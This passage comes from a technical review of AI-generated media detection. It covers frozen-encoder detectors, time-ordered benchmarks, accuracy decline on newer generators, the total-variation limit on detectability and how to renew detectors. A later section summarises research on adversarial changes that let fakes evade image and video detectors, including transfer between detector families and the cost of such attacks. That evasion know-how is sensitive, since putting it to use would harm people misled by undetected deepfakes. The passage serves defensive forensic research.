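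The difference that the detector uses can be measured in the frozen features. The frame-to-frame changes in generated videos had about 80% as much energy as those in real videos, and were more similar across patches. *EA-Swin* (2026) describes a related pattern in V-JEPA 2, another video encoder. In two-dimensional plots, the features of real and generated clips overlapped at first and then separated, and the generated clips followed smoother, more concentrated paths. Such plots can distort distances, so the measurements by Cui and colleagues are better evidence.

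Some methods need no training. In *D3*, Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025) measured how the frame-to-frame change varies over time, in effect an acceleration. They found that the distribution of this acceleration differs between real and generated videos across four datasets.

### Where the media agree and differ

In all three media, how a detector combines an encoder's features can matter as much as the encoder. On the Wikipedia task of extending a human-written paragraph, replacing the last token's state with an average over all tokens lowered the text probe's AUC by 15.5 points. Averaging may dilute the machine-written part, as it does for edited regions in photographs. The final layer is rarely the best choice. Text probes transferred best when they used the middle layers, and speech detectors usually did too. ReMoT made a similar gain on images by using features from every layer.

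Reduced variation also appears in the hidden states of machine-generated text, in regenerated photographs and in the motion of generated video. The speech studies did not measure it, so it may not apply to all generated media.

The media differ most in how well detectors work on new material. The largest DINOv3 model kept its accuracy on images from the internet, and text probes lost only a few points between subsets of a benchmark. Speech detectors with frozen encoders went from 2% error to near chance on deepfakes from the web. These tests are not quite equivalent, because the text probes were tested only within their benchmark. Speech detectors may also be more sensitive to changes in recording conditions, which affect genuine recordings as well as fakes.

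The case for freezing the encoder is strongest for images when a developer has training data from only one generator. In speech, full fine-tuning can do slightly better on some unfamiliar datasets. In text, a commercial detector has the best published error rates, and it may well be fine-tuned. For video, freezing works well when the detector keeps information about how frames change over time, but the evidence comes from a handful of recent studies.

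## How long detection lasts as generators improve

Companies keep releasing new generators, so a detector in regular use soon has to judge images from systems that did not exist when it was trained. Many cross-generator experiments are easier because they include older generators in the test set. With GenImage, for example, researchers usually train on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the held-out generators include BigGAN and guided diffusion, which are both older.

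### Why the order of release matters

Suppose a researcher has images from 36 generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, and holds out four at random for testing. If version 1.5 is one of the four, the training set has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of the other two versions. The detector has then practically trained on a generator that is supposed to be new to it. A random split also lets the detector learn from generators released years after those in the test set.

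A time-ordered split avoids both problems because every test generator is newer than every training generator. As in real use, the detector is tested on a new design without having trained on any later version of it. Epstein, Jain and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023), using 14 generators. Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues turned it into a public benchmark in *AI-GenBench* (2025).

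### AI-GenBench

The benchmark covers 36 generators, from CycleGAN in March 2017 to two versions of FLUX in August 2024. Each generator supplies 4,000 training images and 1,000 test images, with equal numbers of photographs from ImageNet, COCO, LAION-400M and RAISE. The generators form nine windows of four, in order of release. A developer trains a detector on the first window and tests it on the second, then trains it on the first two and tests it on the third, and so on, for eight tests on the next window. The test images go through compression, blur, noise, resizing and cropping to imitate what happens to pictures shared online.

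Pellegrini and colleagues tested three encoders, each both with frozen weights and with all weights fine-tuned. The table shows the averages over the eight next-window tests.

| Encoder | Training | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Frozen | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned | 81.8% | 73.4% |
| CLIP, large transformer | Frozen | 88.5% | 76.3% |
| CLIP, large transformer | Fine-tuned | 92.0% | 85.3% |
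| DINOv2, large transformer | Frozen | 88.5% | 79.3% |
| DINOv2, large transformer | Fine-tuned | 94.2% | 84.1% |

Fine-tuning raised every encoder's AUC by 3.6 to 5.8 points. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in nearly all their comparisons, but they fine-tuned on a single generator. The detector here trains on at least four generators and eventually on 32, so it cannot get a low loss by learning the quirks of one. This probably explains most of the difference. The case for freezing is therefore weaker for a developer who has a large and varied collection of fakes.

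Performance also depends on how the image is given to the detector. In a second version of the test, the detectors received five full-resolution crops instead of the whole image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Frozen DINOv2's AUC stayed at about 89%, but the frozen CLIP transformer's AUC fell to 68.7%.

Performance declined unevenly. The largest drop came when detectors trained on the first seven windows were tested on the eighth, which contains Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and the related DeepFloyd IF. A smaller drop came at the sixth window, with Latent Diffusion, Glide and two other early diffusion systems. Pellegrini and colleagues report no similar drop for the last window, although it includes DALL-E 3 and FLUX. By then the detectors had trained on Stable Diffusion. A detector can apparently keep working for some time as generators improve within a family, then fail quickly when a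 new family arrives.

These results don't measure a rate of decline per year, because each window has four generators regardless of how long they took to appear. One window covers eight months and another covers twenty. The time order also applies only to the classifier's training data, not to the encoders. DINOv2 dates from 2023, so nobody could have built the same detector in 2019. It is newer than nearly every generator outside the last window, so its training data may have included images from generators that the benchmark treats as future ones.

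### A single change of architecture

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) studied one such change in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*. They fitted linear heads to five frozen encoders, using human artworks and images from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They tested the detectors on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which removes noise with a transformer instead of the convolutional network used in the older models.

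The team set aside 10,000 human artworks in ten styles. A captioning program described each one, and the new generator made a picture from the description, so that the generated pictures would be similar to the human artworks in subject and style. The team chose every detector's threshold on images from the older generators and left it unchanged.

| Frozen encoder | Fakes flagged, older generators | Fakes flagged, new generator | False positive rate, new test | AUC, new test |
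|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.7% | 56.8% | 0.2% | 96.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 97.3% | 55.6% | 2.7% | 92.6% |
| EfficientNet | 94.8% | 47.5% | 4.3% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 46.2% | 3.7% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 41.9% | 8.2% | 79.6% |

All five detectors missed between 43% and 58% of the new fakes. Their false alarms hardly changed, so a platform that monitored only complaints from wrongly accused artists would not notice the failure. The detectors did worst on realist paintings, where they caught 34% of the fakes on average, and best on the Japanese print style ukiyo-e, where they caught 76%.

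CLIP still ranks most of the new fakes above human art, with an AUC of 96.6%, but many of those fakes score below the old threshold. Stable Diffusion 3 was also one of the two hardest generators for frozen DINOv3 to detect in the ten-generator test, so the new architecture may have weakened the signal as well as shifted the scores.

### Misinformation images from 2023 to 2025

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested detectors on images from three years of misleading posts on X, rather than on benchmark images that researchers had made or selected. They used Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts, to collect 10,866 images labelled as AI-generated and, matched by year, an equal number of real photographs that had circulated with false captions.

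The team tested six systems as released. Gemma 3, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini are general-purpose models that can answer questions about images. The other three, SPAI, RINE and B-Free, are specialised detectors. RINE is a frozen-feature detector whose classifier was trained on the intermediate layers of CLIP. SPAI models the frequency content of real photographs, and B-Free comes from Guillaro and colleagues' work on matched training pairs. The team did not test any detector built on frozen DINOv3.

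The share of fakes flagged fell by roughly 16 to 36 percentage points between early 2023 and late 2025, depending on the system. The paper gives exact figures for four of them.

| System | Fakes flagged, early 2023 | Fakes flagged, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% |

False positive rates were high from the start but stayed in a narrow range, so nearly all of the loss was in missed fakes. Over the whole period, RINE wrongly flagged 31% of the photographs, and GPT-5-mini, the best system on this measure, wrongly flagged 15%. RINE's accuracy in late 2025 was 54.0%. With equal numbers of fakes and photographs, that implies it flagged about 39% of the fakes and 31% of the photographs, which is little better than guessing.

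Newer generators are the most likely cause of the decline, but the labels add some uncertainty. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned them using keyword searches and Gemma 3, and a manual check agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels and 92% of the "miscaptioned" ones. The general-purpose models may also have been trained on some of the 2023 images, which would inflate their early scores and exaggerate their decline. The team used each system's ordinary threshold and reported no AUC, so it is unclear how much of RINE's loss a new threshold could have recovered.

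### Generators released after December 2024

In 2026 Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested five detectors on 33 generators, 14 of which came out after December 2024. The newer ones include GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Midjourney v7 and the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3. All five detectors were trained on the same images. The team compared each generator's output with five collections of photographs separately and averaged the results.

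Two of the detectors use DINOv3, but neither keeps it strictly frozen. FOX, the team's own detector, is the LoRA-adapted version described earlier, whose features change in training. Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe DINO-MAC, which won a 2026 deepfake detection competition, as a parameter-efficient adaptation of DINOv3, so its features also change. RINE, which they retrained for this test, is the detector that uses frozen features.

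The paper reports the AUC for all 33 generators and for the 14 newest. Since the 33 include the 14, comparing the two figures understates the decline. The averages in the last two columns come from the paper's results for individual generators.

| Detector | All 33 | 14 newer | 19 older | Newer, without FLUX.2 Klein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOX | 96.1% | 93.4% | 98.1% | 96.5% |
| DINO-MAC | 91.5% | 85.6% | 95.9% | 89.0% |
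| B-Free | 91.6% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| RINE | 85.6% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| SPAI | 82.2% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 84.6% |

DINO-MAC's AUC is about 10 points lower on the newer generators than on the older ones, and FOX's is almost 5 points lower. Much of the drop comes from one generator, FLUX.2 Klein, on which FOX scored 53.6%, DINO-MAC 41.0% and RINE 39.6%. Without it, FOX's AUC is less than 2 points lower on the newer generators, and RINE's is no lower. Several other new systems are easy to detect. FOX scored 99.9% on Wan 2.5 and 99.3% on Sora 2, compared with 90.0% on Firefly, which is several years old.

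FLUX.2 Klein's images can be detected. DeFake, an older detector that combines image features with text, reached 86.5% on them, although its average over all 33 generators was lower than FOX's. FOX's training and encoder evidently did not equip it to detect whatever distinguishes these images.

About 98% of the fakes in this test's shared training set came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is newer than most of the 19 "older" test generators. The December 2024 cut-off is the release date of Chameleon, the collection the team used to decide when to stop training, not the date of the training images. The detectors therefore trained on recent images and were tested on both older and newer generators, which is easier than what AI-GenBench requires.

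The test did not include a plain linear probe on frozen DINOv3, which is an important gap. The closest evidence is that such a probe reached near-perfect AUC on PixelDiT and Scale-RAE, which both came out after DINOv3. Newer generators are therefore not necessarily harder to detect, but we can infer little from two research models about the commercial systems of late 2026.

### How well people do

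Two studies found that people, the obvious alternative to an automatic detector, are only a little better than guessing at detecting AI-generated content. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes.

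Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, measured 54% accuracy among 165 participants on a deliberately difficult set of 120 images, which paired real pictures from the web with Midjourney versions. Participants improved little when they tried again. The difficulty of the images lowers this figure, so the difference between 62% and 54% doesn't measure a decline over time.

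These studies did not use the same images as the detector tests, so the results can't be compared exactly. Even so, an AUC above 90% on recent generators is well beyond what people seem to manage by eye. Community Notes writers can also use evidence from outside the image, such as the original photograph or satellite pictures of the place shown.

### Renewing a detector

When a detector starts to miss new fakes, its operator can change the threshold, train a new head or replace the encoder. Each step takes more work than the one before it but can repair failures that the earlier ones cannot.

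#### A new threshold

Changing the threshold requires no training, and Yang and colleagues estimated the correction from about 100 labelled images. A new threshold works when the detector still ranks new fakes above human-made items, as CLIP did on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Thakur and colleagues did not try one, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. If the scores of each class follow a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human art would catch about 70% of the new fakes, up from 57%. One that wrongly flags 5% would catch about 85%.

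FOX also needs a new threshold for some generators. It ranks images from GPT-Image-1.5 well, with an AUC of 94.9%, but its accuracy at the standard threshold of 0.5 is only 72.9%. On Firefly, its AUC is 90.0% and its accuracy is 58.7%. However, a single new threshold may not suit every generator, and using a different one for each requires knowing which generator made the image.

As released, RINE had an average AUC of 68.5% on the 19 older generators and 44.1% on the 14 newer ones, which is worse than chance. Adjusting the decision threshold cannot fix this, because the detector no longer reliably scores generated images higher than real ones.

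#### A new head

Retraining RINE's classifier on newer fakes, with CLIP still frozen, raised its AUC on the 14 newer generators from 44.1% to 83.7%. CLIP's features therefore still contained much of the information needed, but the old classifier did not use it. The new training set also had different photographs, so the newer fakes may not account for the whole gain. The retrained version also failed on FLUX.2 Klein, with an AUC of 39.6%.

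Frozen encoders reduce the computation needed for this kind of renewal, because the developer can run each image through the encoder once and store the result. A large DINOv2 model outputs 1,024 numbers per image, so the features of all 288,000 training images in AI-GenBench would take up about 1.2 gigabytes. Fitting a linear head to them takes little computation. Collecting labelled images from the new generator takes the most effort, but few-label classifiers such as TabPFN need only a few dozen.

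Fine-tuned detectors take longer to update than frozen ones. Running the full AI-GenBench sequence on one consumer graphics card took 26 hours for fine-tuned DINOv2 and 7.5 hours for the frozen version, even without stored features. Training only on the newest images would save time, but the detector then becomes worse at recognising older fakes.

Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, measured this trade-off on the same benchmark. They appear to have fine-tuned whole encoders, since their starting scores match the earlier fine-tuned ones. For DINOv2, they compared three ways of updating after each window:

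| Update | AUC, next window | AUC, past windows | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on all images so far | 94.6% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Train on new images only | 91.7% | 96.2% | 23% |
| New images plus a shrinking share of old ones | 93.4% | 98.7% | 43% |

Keeping a shrinking share of old images preserved most of the performance with less than half the compute. The saving grows as generators accumulate. In a simulated 20-year benchmark, the last update would take about 12% of the compute needed for full retraining. Restarting each update from the encoder's original weights and training on all the images gave only 91.2% on the next window, so what the detector had learned from earlier generators helped with later ones.

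Changes to the training procedure improved detection as much as new data might. Compressing each training image up to three times, as social platforms tend to do, raised DINOv2's AUC on the next window to 95.6%. Training for four passes instead of one raised it to 97.1%, and combining the best choices gave 97.4%. The decline measured by a time-ordered test therefore depends partly on how well the developer trained the detector.

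#### A new encoder

Features stored from an old encoder can't be used with a new one, so the developer has to keep the original images, run all of them through the new encoder, fit a new head and set a new threshold. Most users can't train an encoder such as DINOv3 from scratch and must wait for a large company to release one.

Switching to a newer encoder can improve detection substantially. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared frozen encoders on five GenImage generators, the average AUC was 88.1% for CLIP, 94.7% for DINOv2 and 98.8% for DINOv3. These generators are older, so the results do not show how much lost performance a new encoder would recover on the newest ones. Newer encoders may also have had more AI-made images in their pretraining data, which would improve detection regardless of their design.

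A new encoder can also introduce new errors. Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2, for example, produce many false alarms on WildRF. Each replacement therefore needs its own test of the false positive rate, on photographs like those the detector will be used on.

### The mathematical limit

Renewing a detector can only work while AI-made and human-made content differ. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved that the size of this difference limits how well any detector can perform. They wrote about text, but the theorem applies to any medium.

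The theorem uses total variation distance (TV). TV is the share of AI-made items flagged minus the share of human-made items flagged, for whichever possible rule makes that difference largest. It is 0 if the two kinds of content have identical distributions and 1 if some rule separates them perfectly.

A detector with a threshold is one of these rules, so its true positive rate can never exceed its false positive rate by more than TV:

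TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. The sloping part has a width of 1 − TV and an average height of (1 + TV) / 2, and the flat part has an area of TV. Adding the two areas gives the bound:

AUC ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV) / 2 + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

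| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Most fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 55% | 11% |

The last column matters most when fakes are rare. At a TV of 0.5, the best possible AUC is still fairly high, but a detector that keeps false alarms at 1% must miss about half the fakes.

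#### Why a better encoder cannot raise the limit

An encoder turns an item x into features f(x), and the head flags the item if the features fall in some region. Together, the two steps form a rule for flagging x, and the definition of total variation (TV) distance already covers every such rule. The TV distance between the two classes therefore cannot be larger in feature space than it is between the original items. This holds for any encoder, frozen or fine-tuned, whatever its size or training data.

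An encoder can preserve more of the difference between photographs and fakes, and arrange it so that a simple classifier can find it. DINOv3 outperforms CLIP in this way, without making the images themselves any easier to tell apart. Likewise, when a platform compresses every upload with the same settings, the compression can remove part of the difference but cannot add to it.

#### The reply from many samples

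Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues answered in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the bound for a single item does not apply to a collection. Small differences add up across independent items from the same source, so the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-generated collections approaches 1 as the collections grow.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the AI and human distributions is 0.1, the best rule might flag 60% of AI-made items and 50% of human-made ones, a balanced accuracy of 55% on a single item. Given 100 items from one account, it would flag about 60 if they were all AI-made and about 50 if they were all human-made, so a cut-off of 55 would classify about 84% of accounts correctly. Accuracy rises to about 96% with 300 items and above 99% with 1,000. The number of items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with 1/TV², so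 halving TV requires about four times as many.

A longer text can help in a similar way because it contains more evidence. As expected, Quaremba and colleagues' probe was more accurate on longer passages.

The reply depends on having many items that share an origin. It could help a platform investigate an account that posts hundreds of pictures, but not an editor who has to judge one photograph. The signal is weaker if the account mixes photographs and fakes, and a hundred near-copies of one picture provide little more evidence than one. If the total variation distance between real and generated content is exactly 0, no number of items is enough to tell them apart.

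#### Why the theorem sets no date

The bound gives the best possible AUC for a given TV, but it contains no information about what TV is now or how fast it will fall. Nobody can measure TV directly for something as complex as images, because that would require checking every possible rule. A working detector gives only a minimum. Rearranging the bound gives

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

The frozen DINOv3 probe's AUC on PixelDiT rounds to 100.0%, so the total variation distance (TV) between that test's photographs and fakes must be at least about 0.97. For such images, the mathematical limit on detection was not yet a constraint in early 2026. Differences in subject or source also count towards TV and may account for part of this distance.

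A detector can perform poorly even when TV is well above zero. On FLUX.2 Klein, FOX's AUC of 53.6% is consistent with a TV near zero, but DeFake's 86.5% implies a TV of at least 0.48. A sudden drop in accuracy can therefore mean that a detector needs a new head or encoder, even when generated images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as generators imitate human work more closely. This forecast is plausible, but it is not part of their proof. Developers train image generators partly to make attractive pictures that follow a prompt, which is different from matching the full range of photographs that people take. Even with perfectly realistic images, TV would stay above zero if users asked for different scenes from the ones people photograph. Phone cameras also increasingly use AI to process ordinary photographs, which could bring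 the two distributions closer together even if generators do not improve.

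## Tests against deliberate evasion

A detector can fail long before generated images become indistinguishable from photographs, because someone can alter a fake to evade detection. Compression, blur and rephotographing also alter files, but they aren't chosen for their effect on a detector. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that FOX was more robust than rival detectors to compression, downscaling, noise and blur. They suggest this robustness comes from DINOv3's pretraining, which rewards similar features for different views of the same picture.

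Stability under random changes gives a detector little protection against changes chosen to move its score. When thousands of pixels change at random, some changes raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel, whereas chosen changes all move the score in the same direction.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors against random noise and against changes chosen to evade detection. The noise lowered the average AUC by 10% to 16%, depending on its strength. The chosen changes, with the same maximum size per pixel, lowered it by 65% to 87%.

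### What the attacker knows

Test results depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole detector, including the classifier's weights. A grey-box attacker knows only the encoder, which is a realistic case for frozen-feature detectors because most of them use one of a few public encoders. A black-box attacker has neither the encoder nor the classifier and relies on image changes made against other detectors. Some black-box attackers can also submit images and see the resulting scores.

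### The RAID benchmark

RAID is a set of altered images for testing detectors, unrelated to the text benchmark of the same name. Eddoubi and colleagues took 4,800 photographs and used their captions to generate a matching picture with each of four diffusion models. They gave the fakes the same file format and compression as the photographs. They then altered all 24,000 images to mislead a group of seven detectors and produced 216,000 altered images by using three methods at three strengths each.

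The team altered real photographs to look fake and fake ones to look real, so a detector's AUC can fall far below 0.5. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the AUC at the middle attack strength was 0.00 for five of the seven detectors and 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. The seven included fully trained networks and detectors built on CLIP, so freezing the encoder gave no protection by itself.

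Changes at the middle strength can be visible, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not describe them as imperceptible. At the lowest strength, which distorts images much less, every detector's AUC was 0.03 or lower.

The team also tested whether image changes designed to fool one detector would fool another. The table shows how much of its AUC each detector lost at the middle attack strength, as a percentage of the original value. RAID calls this the "attack success rate", but it is not the share of images that fooled the detector. RINE, DRCT-CLIP and the 2023 probe all use CLIP. CNNDetection and the detector by Corvi and colleagues are convolutional networks based on ResNet-50.

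| Changes made against | 2023 CLIP probe | RINE | DRCT-CLIP | CNNDetection | Corvi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 CLIP probe | 100% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| RINE | 77.6% | 93.7% | 89.3% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| DRCT-CLIP | 91.6% | 95.4% | 100% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| CNNDetection | 7.3% | 35.2% | 2.2% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Corvi | 9.9% | 41.4% | 7.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| The six other detectors together | 86.5% | 94.3% | 97.6% | 73.5% | 87.0% |

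Changes made against one CLIP-based detector lowered the AUC of the other two by at least 77.6%, but lowered that of the two convolutional detectors by at most 5.5%. Changes made against one convolutional detector also made the other fail, but mostly had little effect on the CLIP-based ones. An attacker who guesses the wrong family may therefore achieve very little. In the last row, changes made against a mixed group of detectors worked on both families, even though the group never included the detector being tested.

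Detectors that were not used to build RAID did better on average, though results varied widely. A linear classifier on DINOv2 fell from an AUC of 0.85 to 0.73. DDA, which also uses DINOv2, fell from 0.93 to 0.34, so the encoder alone does not determine how well a detector resists evasion. Effort lost only 20% of its AUC, but it fell from 0.70 to 0.56, which is close to chance.

Commercial detectors are vulnerable too. In a small test by Eddoubi and colleagues, the Sightengine detector flagged 66% of 50 unaltered fakes and none of the altered versions. Hive's detector flagged 60% of the unaltered fakes and 44% of the altered versions. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) also reports that Hive's detector is vulnerable, and the company confirmed the results. In the paper's tests of research detectors, attackers without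 inside knowledge pushed the AUC as low as 4.1%, and many of the changes still worked after processing similar to that of social media platforms.

### Why detectors with the same encoder fail together

If x is a fake and x′ is the altered version, a linear probe's score before the sigmoid changes by

w · (f(x′) − f(x))

Two probes on the same frozen encoder have different weights w, but when an image is altered, the change in its features, f(x′) − f(x), is the same for both. Both probes have learned to score fakes higher than photographs, so an alteration that moves an image's features from the region of fakes to that of photographs will usually lower both scores.

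RAID's results fit this explanation. The three CLIP-based detectors have different classifiers, and the team retrained only one of them on RAID's source dataset. RINE uses features from CLIP's intermediate layers, yet it failed along with the others. Joint failure could have other causes, however. The two convolutional detectors share no frozen encoder, but they have similar architectures and the same training data.

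This weakness limits the benefit of retraining the head, as described in the previous section. A new head on the same encoder still receives the same f(x′), so it helps only if it can use features that the alteration left mostly intact. Keeping the head secret has the same limitation. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who knows only the public encoder can defeat some detectors, although DINOv2 resisted better than CLIP. None of these tests included a probe on DINOv3, which performs best on ordinary images.

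### Encoders trained to resist small changes

One defence keeps the linear probe but replaces CLIP with a version trained to give similar features before and after an attack. Mavali and colleagues report AUCs of 69.0% and 75.7% for defended detectors under one of the strongest attacks, against nearly 0% for undefended ones. Performance on unaltered images generally fell only modestly. These attackers had no inside knowledge of the detector.

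*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on video against attackers who had full knowledge of the detector. The benchmark has 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, protests and other political events. Some attacks tried to hide a fake from the detector, and others tried to "frame" real footage so that the detector would flag it.

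They explain the results by comparing two distances. A fake's margin is how far its score lies above the threshold τ, divided by the length of the weight list:

margin = (s(x) − τ) / ‖w‖

The attack's reach is the furthest that a permitted change can move the clip's features towards the threshold, measured in the same units as the margin. The fake stays flagged if its margin is at least as large as the reach. In the tests, the reach grew almost in proportion to the permitted change. As an invented example, if a fake has a margin of 0.3 and a change of one gray level (one step on a pixel's 0 to 255 scale) gives a reach of 0.1, the detector should keep flagging it up to about three gray levels. The same calculation predicted the share of clips that would change label at four gray levels to within 11 percentage points.

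The encoder has the largest effect on the reach, so a better head on an ordinary encoder can change it only a little. The table compares four detectors, each set to flag 5% of unaltered real clips. Robust CLIP and Δ-CLIP are encoders trained on altered images and kept frozen here. Tau-Anchor, the team's own detector, fine-tunes the last four blocks of Δ-CLIP on altered real and generated clips. An added training term pushes the fakes nearest the threshold further above it.

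| Detector | AUC, unaltered | Fakes flagged, unaltered | Fakes flagged, 2 gray levels | Fakes flagged, 4 gray levels | Real clips flagged, 2 gray levels | Real clips flagged, 4 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, frozen | 78.1% | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust CLIP, frozen | 77.4% | 39.4% | at most 28.9% | at most 23.9% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
| Δ-CLIP, frozen | 63.8% | 18.2% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
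| Tau-Anchor, fine-tuned | 94.1% | 77.9% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 14.1% | 22.2% |

Robust CLIP gave partial protection while barely reducing ordinary AUC. Δ-CLIP was hard to attack but detected few fakes even without an attack. Fine-tuning fixed most of this weakness, so the best defence here does not use a frozen encoder. Tau-Anchor still missed a third of the fakes when attacks could change pixels by two gray levels, and attacks stronger than those the team tried may exist.

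Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, got much worse results with robust versions of CLIP. Accuracy on unaltered GenImage images fell from 91.8% to 79.8%, and accuracy under one strong attack was only about 11%. They allowed changes of up to eight gray levels, which was probably more than the detector could tolerate for most images. Their larger drop on unaltered images may partly reflect a misplaced threshold, since they measured accuracy, which depends on the threshold, while Cakiroglu and colleagues measured AUC.

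### Training on altered images

Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels to the training set. It is the standard defence in image recognition, but Zhang and colleagues found that it often ruins AI-image detectors. On GenImage, three forms of it lowered the 2023 CLIP detector's accuracy on unaltered images from 91.8% to between 50% and 57%. Average accuracy under attack rose from 8% to between 26% and 34%, still worse than guessing. The same training did not collapse when the team applied it to the task of telling dogs from cats. They suggest that the features of real and fake images become mixed as training makes the detector less sensitive to small changes.

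Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five face-deepfake detectors, none of which used a frozen foundation model. Training the detectors on three kinds of attack barely changed their average AUC on unaltered images, which went from 95.4% to 95.1%. The share of altered images that fooled the detectors fell from 85.7% to 1.1% when the attacks matched those in training. On a different collection of faces, however, that share rose from 53.0% to 59.1%.

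These results conflict less than they seem to. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas used a fixed set of altered images for a fifth of the training data, which is an easier task than resisting new attacks throughout training. They also made the test attacks against the original detectors, so the 1.1% does not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it. Tau-Anchor was tested against such attackers and kept much of its performance, perhaps because its encoder had already learned to resist small changes.

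### Extra features, mixed encoders and private encoders

Another approach gives the detector information that existing attacks do not target. In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) gave six detectors additional statistics about each image's frequencies and fine noise. The best detector's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 97.15% on an existing set of attack images. The additions required long training and a lot of computing power.

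The attack images were made before the defence existed. Cakiroglu and colleagues later tested a version of the defence against attackers who knew the whole detector. On AIGVDBench, a general video benchmark, it flagged every unaltered fake and had an AUC of 99.7%, so the defence did not noticeably weaken detection on ordinary material. When the attackers altered the fakes by two gray levels, it flagged none of them.

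RAID's transfer results suggest that combining encoders from different families would make evasion harder. A platform could run a CLIP-based detector and a convolutional one, and flag an image if either does. Changes made to fool one detector would usually leave the other working. False alarms would increase, to as much as 4% of photographs if each detector wrongly flags 2%. The benefit would also shrink once attackers learned of the combination, since changes made against RAID's mixed group misled detectors from both families.

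A private encoder would remove the middle level of attacker knowledge, but changes designed to fool other detectors could still work. Most organisations would have to make one by fine-tuning a public encoder. Fine-tuning can hurt performance on unseen generators, and the new encoder may still be similar enough to the public one to share its weaknesses.

### Randomised checks and certified bounds

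Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence called TRIM, which leaves the detector unchanged. TRIM flags predictions that are unusually confident or uncertain, and ones that change when the image is randomly blurred, cropped or flipped, then reverses the detector's label for them. On GenImage, this raised the 2023 CLIP detector's average accuracy under attack from 8.0% to 83.9%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 91.8% to 85.2%.

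The team also tested two attacks designed against TRIM, and accuracy fell to 57.8%. Those attacks targeted only the confidence check, not the random processing, so the results don't show how TRIM would do against an attacker who accounted for both. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* describes a related method that averages a detector's predictions over several slightly different versions of an image.

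A certified bound is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result, which would end this cycle of defence and attack. The usual method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the original cannot overturn it, whatever the attacker knows.

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used this method to guarantee that a watermark resists removal and forgery as long as changes to the image stay within a limit. This guarantee covers only images whose generator added a watermark. Certification also takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of noisy copies in the tens or hundreds of thousands per input. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per copy, 100,000 copies would take about 17 minutes.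 The noise could also hide the traces that a passive detector relies on, since strong noise already makes the DINOv3 detector miss more fakes.

### The cost of evasion

An attacker needs little computing power. Eddoubi and colleagues ran their group attack on thousands of images in eight hours on one graphics processor, which is seconds per image. Technical skill is a larger obstacle until someone shares working software. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single alteration could be reused across videos and misled detectors it had not been designed for.

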